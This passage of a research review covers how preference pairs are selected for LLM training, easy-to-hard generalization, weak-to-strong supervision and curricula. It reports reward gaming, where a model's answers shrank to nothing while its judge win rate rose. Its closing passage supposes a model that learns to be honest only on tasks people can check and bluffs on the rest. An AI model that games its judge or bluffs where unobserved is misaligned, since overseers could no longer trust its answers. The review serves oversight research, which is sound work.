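Everything so far concerns pairs that already have labels. If labels are expensive, developers can instead choose which pairs to send to a judge, an approach called active learning. Its simplest form, *uncertainty sampling*, picks the items whose labels the model finds hardest to predict. If the model gives one answer a probability p of winning, the expected information in the label, in bits, is

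H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

A preference label adds almost no information if the model could have predicted it. When the model gives one response probability p of being preferred, the label's expected information is 1 bit if p is 50%, 0.47 bits if it is 90% and 0.08 bits if it is 99%.

But a surprising label need not be a useful one. If two answers are equally good, the judge may as well toss a coin, and the label then carries a full bit of information about nothing but the toss. To avoid such pairs, developers can train several models and look for disagreement among them:

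information about the models = H(average p) − average of H(p)

If ten models all give 50%, the result is zero, because they don't disagree. If five give 95% and five give 5%, the average is still 50%, but the result is 0.71 bits, because the label will show which five were right. This part of the uncertainty, which more data can remove, is called *epistemic uncertainty*. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, combined it with a preference for varied prompts and needed 33% to 68% fewer labels on two sets of human preferences. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) compares other rules, which choose the pairs that together allow the most precise estimate of a reward model's parameters.

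*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sampled 16 answers to each request and sent the judge the two on which 100 small reward networks disagreed most. One request asked whether a comment about water in food was positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

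### Active selection against random selection

*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) applied active learning to DPO. Perhaps surprisingly, it selected the pairs with the largest margins, in either direction, instead of ties. Until such a pair is labeled, nobody knows whether the model is confidently right or confidently wrong about it. DPO hardly changes the model if it is right, but makes a large correction if it is wrong. A variant first narrowed the prompts to those on which the model's answers had high entropy.

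They trained two models of about 800 million parameters, one to complete movie reviews positively and one to summarize Reddit posts. They used GPT-4 both to provide the labels and to do the final judging. The table gives win rates averaged over nine runs.

| Task | Labels | Random | High entropy | Large gap | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Reviews | 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
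| Reviews | 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries | 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

High entropy alone, which is closest to plain uncertainty sampling, made little difference. Selecting by gap had no effect in the first round, when the model had not yet learned any preferences. It helped most at 256 labels, and by 768 its lead on reviews had shrunk to 2 points. The researchers confirmed that it selected many pairs about which the model was confidently wrong. Selective DPO would drop these pairs, but here a fairly consistent judge applied one stated standard to the model's own answers, so a confident disagreement was more likely to be the model's error than the label's.

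The advantage did not appear in a larger test. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the version that combines entropy and gap on four newer models of up to 7 billion parameters, with about 10,000 labels per run. Active selection did not consistently improve win rate. When GPT-5-mini judged answers for harmlessness and helpfulness, random selection was ahead by 3 to 19 points, depending on the model. Each round of active selection also took about 20 times as long as random selection (181 seconds instead of 9).

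Active selection did prevent some large losses in general ability. With two of the weaker judges, Gemma 2B lost about 10 and 12 points of accuracy on general benchmarks after random selection, and practically none after active selection. These are averages of only three runs, which varied widely, and this suggests that random selection occasionally did severe damage rather than harming every model. Oh and colleagues tested a single selection rule, so their result is stronger evidence against that rule than against active learning as a whole.

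*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared many more rules for choosing which answers to label. For each request, 30 open models wrote answers, and a set of small reward networks estimated how good each answer was and how uncertain that estimate was. A rule then chose two answers, and a large language model scored both for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. The table shows gains in points for an 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on the pairs. The last column is for a separate reward model trained on the same pairs.

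| How the rule chose two answers | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Reward model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | +5.6 | +7.7 | +27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | +1.8 | +2.0 | +29.7 |
| Two answers likely to be the best (DTS) | +1.3 | +3.7 | +22.4 |
| Likely best against likely worst (DRTS) | +14.3 | +25.9 | +31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | +13.7 | +28.1 | +33.9 |

Labeling 5,000 to 10,000 pairs with large expected differences in quality worked better than labeling 60,000 random pairs. Choosing uncertain pairs was worse than choosing at random for DPO and about as good for the reward model, where Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 2 points as noise. The results also depend on the training method, since random pairs did much better with two alternatives to DPO than with DPO itself, though only in large numbers.

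Labeling a pair of similar answers can thus help a reward model learn to separate good answers from bad ones, even though the pair gives DPO little contrast to learn from. Asghari and colleagues trained their reward model on the most uncertain pairs, but much of the language model's training used the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their 9-billion-parameter Gemma model matched one trained conventionally on 200,000.

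Active selection accounts for only part of that tenfold saving. The conventional run labeled only answers from the original model, whereas the new system kept updating the model and labeling its latest answers, which improved results considerably even when pairs were chosen at random. The researchers also predict a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but this extends a fitted curve far beyond their data.

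### When people disagree

Some pairs are near-ties because people want different things. One reader likes a brief answer and another a thorough one. Suppose a share q of people prefer answer A, and training includes every person's choice. The average push on A's margin is then proportional to

q − σ(m)

which reaches zero when σ(m) = q. If 60% prefer A, the margin settles at ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41, and the model's implied preference matches the public's. With only one person's label, the push is 1 − σ(m), which never reaches zero. Training then drives the model towards certainty about a choice that four in ten people would reject.

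A crude remedy is label smoothing, which assumes every label has the same chance of being wrong. Gao, Li and colleagues set the chance of a correct label at 60% and saw no benefit. Length-controlled win rates were 15.2% for Mistral and 17.7% for Llama, compared with 15.1% and 18.2% for plain DPO. Smoothing all labels equally weakens clear labels along with doubtful ones, so the experiment is a weak test of whether modeling real disagreement would help.

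Machine judges add their own inconsistency. When Muldrew and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 about the same 50 pairs twice, it gave the same verdict only about 60% of the time, while chance agreement would be 50%. GPT-4 was consistent on more than 90%. A consistent judge can still hide human disagreement by always siding with the same group. None of these selection experiments compares several people's verdicts on the same pair, so they can't separate divided opinion from careless labeling or from a distinction that the model is too weak to detect. The difference matters because developers might want to correct a careless label, save a subtle pair for a larger model, and keep both sides of a real dispute.

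### Style, length and truth

Most of these results are win rates from a judge model, which can rise while the answers get worse. In one run, Oh and colleagues trained Gemma 2B against a reward model built for safety. Its answers to 16 sample prompts shrank from an average of 206 characters to zero by step 500, yet its win rate rose above 70%. A Llama model trained against a weaker judge answered "What does naphthalene do?" with a remark about an election. A judge may also reward a claim it cannot check, the error that the conservative reward model described earlier was designed to avoid. In Asghari and colleagues' experiment, a single reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied both the training labels and the final win rates, so the results show how efficiently a model learned to score well with that reward model.

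Two of the studies measured truthfulness separately, with TruthfulQA. Melikidze and colleagues' gains from pairs with large quality gaps are the more encouraging result, but their judge scored answers partly on truthfulness, so the labels favored truthful answers. Selective DPO's results were less favorable. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | TruthfulQA, DPO | TruthfulQA, Selective DPO | GSM8K, DPO | GSM8K, Selective DPO |
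|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 53.1 | 52.0 | 30.4 | 14.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.9 | 63.8 | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 53.5 | 51.3 | 54.8 | 48.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 57.0 | 54.7 | 44.4 | 43.7 |

On three of the four models, dropping the harder half of the pairs made answers slightly less truthful than training on all of them, though the judges liked the answers much better. Math scores fell on all four models, partly because many of the dropped pairs were math problems and partly because Mistral stopped giving answers in the required format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised Mistral's scores to 57.2% on TruthfulQA and 28.6% on GSM8K, so a few more hard pairs can matter a lot.

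Gao, Li and colleagues also suggest that their method reduces hallucination. Their evidence is that the trained model assigned higher probability to its own answers and ranked preference pairs more accurately, but a model can assign high probability to a false answer.

TruthfulQA is a narrow test, because a model can do well on it without learning to admit ignorance about obscure facts. None of the studies tested whether selecting pairs by difficulty changed abstention or calibration, but there is reason to expect some harm. If a model has learned to favor a confident guess over "I don't know", a pair that correctly prefers the honest answer will have a strongly negative margin. A filter based on loss can't distinguish that pair from a labeling mistake, so Selective DPO would discard it.

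## Does training on easy items prepare a model for hard ones?

People make more labeling errors on harder tasks. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) note in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* that PhD students and PhD holders are wrong as much as 40% of the time on some specialized physics problems. A developer who trains on such problems may therefore be training on wrong answers. *Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising a model on work that people can't reliably judge. Developers could avoid it by training only on items that people label well, provided that the model also improves on harder ones. This carry-over is called *easy-to-hard generalization*.

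Studies of it disagree, partly because some define difficulty by what people find hard and others by what models find hard.

### Early evidence

Hase and colleagues trained models on either easy or hard questions and tested them only on hard ones. They measured

supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

where each term is accuracy on the hard test after training on easy questions, hard questions or nothing. Suppose a model gets 50% right without training, 80% after training on hard questions and 74% after training on easy ones. It has then recovered 24 of 30 points, or 80% of the gap.

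Their main model was the base version of Llama 2 70B. The questions covered school science, college science, general knowledge and grade-school math. They measured hardness in seven ways, including school grade, expert rating, the number of reasoning steps and the loss of smaller models. They either put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, trained a probe, or fine-tuned a LoRA adapter on 160 examples. Using easy questions usually recovered 70% to 100% of the gap, though fine-tuning on easy math problems recovered less.

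Ten school questions can't teach a model college physics, so the examples probably helped the model use what it had learned in pre-training. The examples helped less as the difference in difficulty grew. On college science questions, eighth-grade science examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade science examples recovered 57%.

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied competition math problems with difficulty levels from 1 to 5. A 34-billion-parameter model fine-tuned only on solutions to problems at levels 1 to 3 scored 32.2% on a test of all levels, compared with 35.4% for one fine-tuned on solutions at every level.

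They then trained a reward model on the easy levels and used it to score attempts at the hard ones, because judging a solution is often easier than writing one. When they used the reward model to help choose among many sampled solutions, accuracy improved most on the hard levels. Reinforcement learning with the same kind of reward worked less well. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 28.2% to 45.4% on the easy levels but only from 12.2% to 14.9% on the hard ones, which is about seven more problems out of roughly 260.

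### Weak supervisors and strong students

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) simulated an unreliable supervisor. They fine-tuned a small model on a task, had it label new items, and trained a larger model, the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the student becomes more accurate than its supervisor. They measured the student's accuracy gain over the supervisor as a fraction of the gain achieved by a large model trained on correct labels.

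The results varied by task, with models from the GPT-4 family:

- On 22 language classification tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half.
- On chess puzzles, they recovered more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but almost nothing with the smallest supervisors.
- On predicting which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, they usually recovered about 10%, and almost never more than 20%.

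Predicting preferences is the closest of these tasks to alignment training, and it had the worst results. On the classification tasks, adding a loss term that reinforced the student's own confident predictions raised recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student. Because this term pushes the student towards certainty, it could plausibly make calibration worse.

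In these experiments the labels covered hard items but were often wrong. Burns and colleagues also trained models on correct labels for easy items alone, using chess puzzles rated below a cut-off that they varied from 800 to 1,300. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, often up to a rating of 1,500 or more. On puzzles rated 2,000 or above, they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

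### Why a later study found less transfer

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, defined difficulty entirely by what models get right. They collected the published results of thousands of language models on six benchmarks and fitted a formula from educational testing:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The researchers fitted an ability score for each model and a difficulty score for each question, so that a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly when the two scores are equal. They sorted each benchmark's questions into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned a model on one group at a time, and tested it on the other nine.

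Fine-tuning mostly helped on groups of questions similar in difficulty to the training questions. With larger gaps in either direction, accuracy often fell below that of the model before fine-tuning. The pattern was broadly the same across seven Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Mislabeled questions don't seem to explain the pattern, since a manual check of the hardest group of grade-school math problems found only five, less than 4% of the group.

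Kordi and colleagues attribute the conflict with earlier work partly to human ratings of difficulty. For example, one third-grade science question, which asks what happens to a rolling ball when it is pushed in the direction it is already moving, was in the hardest tenth for models. Training on items that people call easy can therefore include practice on many items that models find hard. This can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues also saw strong transfer with their loss-based measure.

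The finer grouping probably matters too, because ten groups include much larger gaps in difficulty than a split into easy, medium and hard. Hase's results weakened as the gap widened.

Another likely reason is that the studies started from different models. Hase and colleagues mostly used a base model, which gains a lot from learning how to answer questions at all. Kordi and colleagues used models that developers had already trained as assistants, so there was less to gain. On ARC, the school science benchmark, training on any one group made almost no difference to performance on the others, easy or hard. Some groups were also tiny, with about 117 questions in ARC and 76 in a set of mystery stories. Training for five epochs on so few questions could easily harm a model.

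### Further transfer with reinforcement learning

SFT may be a poor test of easy-to-hard generalization, because it teaches a model to reproduce particular solutions. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) compared SFT with GRPO on artificial word problems whose difficulty is measured by the number of reasoning steps. They trained the models on problems with one to five steps and tested them on problems with up to 18. The table shows accuracy before and after GRPO.

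| Steps in test problem | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (hardest in training) | 39% → 90% | 75% → 98% | 66% → 80% |
| 6 | 16% → 87% | 70% → 98% | 59% → 81% |
| 8 | 18% → 71% | 59% → 95% | 41% → 60% |
| 10 | 5% → 60% | 62% → 94% | 33% → 53% |
| 11 to 18 | 3% → 27% | 44% → 87% | 20% → 28% |

The gains extended well beyond the training range, though for two of the models they shrank considerably on the longest problems. On two other kinds of artificial problem, SFT sometimes made models worse at the harder levels.

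Ordinary math problems give similar results. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) reports that GRPO training on levels 1 to 3 of competition math worked about as well as training on all five. On problems with numerical answers, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 39.4% after training on the lower levels and 39.0% after training on all of them. Training on simpler grade-school problems raised the score to 44.6%. A 0.5-billion-parameter model did worse after training on the grade-school problems, so a very small model may need training problems closer to those on the test.

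*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) takes this approach furthest. It uses labels only for easy problems, which make up 10% of the data, and then lets the model keep improving itself. On three models, the method outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning with labels.

Easy items can also make it possible to learn hard ones. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks. Before training, it solved none of the hard problems. After GRPO on hard problems alone, it still solved none, as expected when every group of answers earns zero reward. After training on a mix of four difficulty levels, it solved at least 21% of the hard problems. On competition math, where the model already solved some hard problems, training on hard problems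 alone helped, but less than training on the mix (38.2% against 46.3%).

Very easy items alone are not enough, however. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies small networks on artificial tasks. Networks trained on mixtures that included simple examples solved problems harder than any in training. Training failed without the simple examples, and also with only the simplest ones.

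If developers have no easier items, they can rewrite the hard ones. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) turns open-ended problems that a model fails into multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank versions. The researchers sampled correct solutions to these easier versions, fine-tuned the model on them, and tested it on the original problems. Accuracy reached 11.1% after training on questions with four options, 15.5% with ten options, and 18.9% with fill-in-the-blank questions. Some of this accuracy may come from memorization, because the test reused the training problems, but the models also did fairly well on unseen math problems. The method still needs a correct answer to each problem, so it helps with problems that are too hard for the model but not with ones that are too hard for people.

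A harder problem in these experiments is usually a longer version of an easy one. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) separates the effect of length from the effect of changing a problem's form, such as switching between code and ordinary language. Training on easy instances improved performance on hard ones with every method except plain SFT, and GRPO did best. When the form changed, transfer was close to zero or negative.

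### Clean easy labels or noisy hard ones?

Suppose that 2% of the labels on easy items are wrong and 30% of those on hard items. A thousand easy items then contain 20 wrong answers, and a thousand hard ones contain 300. If the labels are yes or no and the errors are random, correct and incorrect labels partly cancel, and the average push towards the right answer is proportional to

1 − 2e

where e is the error rate. This is 0.96 for the easy items and 0.40 for the hard ones. By a standard result in learning theory, the number of examples needed grows roughly with 1 / (1 − 2e)², so it would take about 5.8 times as many hard labels as easy ones to learn equally well. If each hard label also costs twice as much, the hard set costs nearly twelve times as much.

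That calculation assumes that an easy item teaches as much about hard questions as a hard item does. Hase and colleagues tested the trade-off with high-school and college science questions, always giving the college labels twice the error rate. Training on the high-school questions worked better once the error rates reached 10% for high-school labels and 20% for college labels. Easy labels with 2% errors would presumably have beaten hard labels with 30% errors by a wider margin in that experiment.

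With enough data, though, it matters more whether the errors follow a pattern. The model in the earlier example gets 50% of hard questions right before training and 80% after training on perfect hard labels. If training on easy items recovers 70% of that gap, the model reaches 71%, ignoring the few wrong labels on easy items. A very large set of hard labels with random errors could still bring it close to 80%. But if the labeler makes predictable mistakes and the model learns to copy them all, it ends at 70%, however many labels it is trained on. If easy items recovered only half of the gap, the model would reach 65%, so hard labels would be the better choice even if the model copied all the labeler's mistakes.

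Burns and colleagues observed this difference. When they flipped labels at random, students became much more accurate than the labels. When they added the weak supervisor's opinion to every prompt, making it trivial to copy, students recovered only about 0.2% of the gap. People's mistakes on hard questions probably fall between these two cases, since many come from shared misconceptions or trusting a confident tone.

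Wrong labels also affect reinforcement learning. If the reference answer to a problem is wrong and one sampled answer matches it, GRPO makes that answer more likely and the others less likely, including any that are correct.

### Does the order matter?

A developer who uses both easy and hard items must also decide when to introduce each. Bengio and colleagues gave *curriculum learning* its name in 2009. A curriculum starts with easy examples and gradually adds harder ones, as a school does. *Self-paced learning*, which followed in 2010, lets the model's current loss decide what is easy. It chooses which items to include by minimizing

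Σ vᵢ × (Lᵢ − λ)

where Lᵢ is the loss on item i, vᵢ is 1 if the item is included and 0 if not, and λ is a threshold. The best choice is to include every item with a loss below λ. Training alternates between choosing items and updating the model, and raises λ over time. In SFT, known items would therefore tend to come first and failed items last. Mislabeled items would also come late, because the model finds their answers improbable.

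*When Do Curricula Work?* (2020) tested whether the order of training examples matters, using more than 25,000 image classifiers. Order made no useful difference in standard training. Starting with easy images helped when training time was short or labels were noisy, which is when postponing difficult and mislabeled images should matter most.

Results for language models are similarly mixed. Mordig and colleagues compared uniform random sampling with several curricula, using the same number of updates for each. The curricula did not consistently improve either SFT or GRPO. On the longest word problems, accuracy after GRPO differed by at most about two points between random sampling and an easy-to-hard order. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) reports that an easy-to-hard order led to better performance on hard problems and the reverse order to better performance on easy ones,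 but neither matched uniform mixing overall. A model may do best on what it was trained on last, much as training on a final batch of known facts helps it recall what it has stored.

Parashar and colleagues make the strongest case for a curriculum in reinforcement learning. Their schedule gives difficulty level k, numbered from 0 to 3, a sampling probability proportional to

exp(−(x − k)² / 2σ²), with x = 3 × (t / T)^β

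where t / T is the fraction of training completed. The focus x moves from the easiest level to the hardest. A small β moves it sooner, so that halfway through training it has reached 2.5 with β = 0.25 but only 1.8 with β = 0.75. A large σ mixes in more of the other levels. The table shows accuracy on hard problems for the Qwen model. Countdown asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number.

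| Schedule | Block planning | Countdown | Competition math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 26.3% | 18.1% | 46.3% |
| One level at a time | 5.8% | 31.5% | 46.7% |
| Gradual, β = 0.25, σ = 0.75 | 32.9% | 18.9% | 47.9% |
| Gradual, β = 0.5, σ = 0.5 | 10.5% | 41.0% | 48.7% |
| Gradual, β = 0.75, σ = 0.25 | 2.0% | 17.1% | 46.7% |

In their main comparison, Parashar and colleagues report the best of the three gradual settings for each task, which overstates the method's benefit. A developer who chose one setting in advance could have done much worse than random order on block planning. Another table in the paper gives a different random-order result for that task, 21.1%, so differences of a few points may mean little. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the best gradual schedule was no better than random order on hard Countdown problems (46.5% against 47.9%), but it was 10 points better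 on hard math problems.

Some other studies find that order matters. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) reports that order can substantially change mathematical reasoning even with the same data and training budget. In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026), staged difficulty beat training only on medium problems on a moderately harder test in three GRPO runs, but the two groups practiced on different problems, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of order.

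Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, offer an explanation for the disagreement. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three tasks with the same amount of training. A mixed schedule followed the curriculum but drew half of each stage's items at random.

| Task | Easy to hard | Mixed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
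| Sudoku | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% |
| Artificial math problems | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% |
| Programming | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% |

They measured how much a training step on hard items helps with easy ones:

relative transfer = (g_easy · g_hard) / (g_easy · g_easy)

where g_easy and g_hard are the gradients on the two kinds of item. A value of 1 means that a step on hard items lowers the loss on easy items as much as direct practice would, and a negative value means that it raises that loss. Transfer from hard to easy was strong in Sudoku, so the model could finish on hard puzzles without losing its skill at easy ones. It was much weaker in the other two tasks, where the model needed continued practice on easy items. A schedule that adjusted the mix to this measure did best on all three tasks, though by only 1.2 points on programming.

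A curriculum may help more when giving up is an attractive option. *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima* (2026) simulates a simple learner that can either reach a distant target or settle near zero ("quitting"). The type and timing of the curriculum mattered most when the risk of quitting was high. Saying "I don't know" to everything is a similar trap, so the order of training items might matter more for honesty than for math. The staged honesty methods described earlier don't test this, because they change the rewards rather than the difficulty of the items.

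### Does honesty carry over?

These experiments measure accuracy, or agreement with human preferences. For oversight, it also matters whether a model that learns to admit ignorance where people can check its answers will do so where they can't. There seems to be no direct test of this. Researchers could train a model to decline questions with reliable public answers, then test it on questions that only a few experts can answer. Comparing it with a second model trained to decline on the experts' questions would show how much of the possible improvement had carried over.

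Some related results are encouraging. Kang's and Yang's models seem to abstain based on an internal estimate of what they know, which needn't depend on whether a person could check the answer. Hase and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on easy questions may draw on an internal representation of truth that works at any level of difficulty. If so, honesty trained on easy questions could carry over to hard ones.

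Other results suggest that training on easy items can prepare a model badly for hard ones. Gao's model stopped abstaining, even on harder questions, after training with KARL on questions it mostly got right. But those questions were easy for the model, while oversight requires questions that are easy for people to check, which can be very different. For example, a person may need only a minute to look up an obscure figure's birthday that the model doesn't know. Developers can therefore train a model to admit ignorance without using any questions that people would struggle to label.

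That practice may still not carry over to a different kind of task. After training on Google queries, Gao's Llama model declined science questions almost at random, although people can easily check those too. Work that people can't check often also takes a different form, such as a long proof or a large program. Models often failed to transfer procedures they had learned in one form to another.

Calibration has a similar problem, since a model that learns its usual level of confidence on easy items may be overconfident on harder ones. Using a weaker model to label the hard items doesn't remove this problem, because *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves bounds that tie the student model's calibration error to that of its weaker teacher.

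Rewards could also teach a model to treat checked and unchecked tasks differently. If training mixes the two, and bluffs on unchecked tasks earn points, as in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, a model that can tell the two apart could learn to be honest only on the checked ones. Leaving out the unchecked tasks avoids rewarding such bluffs, but then training never corrects the model on those tasks.
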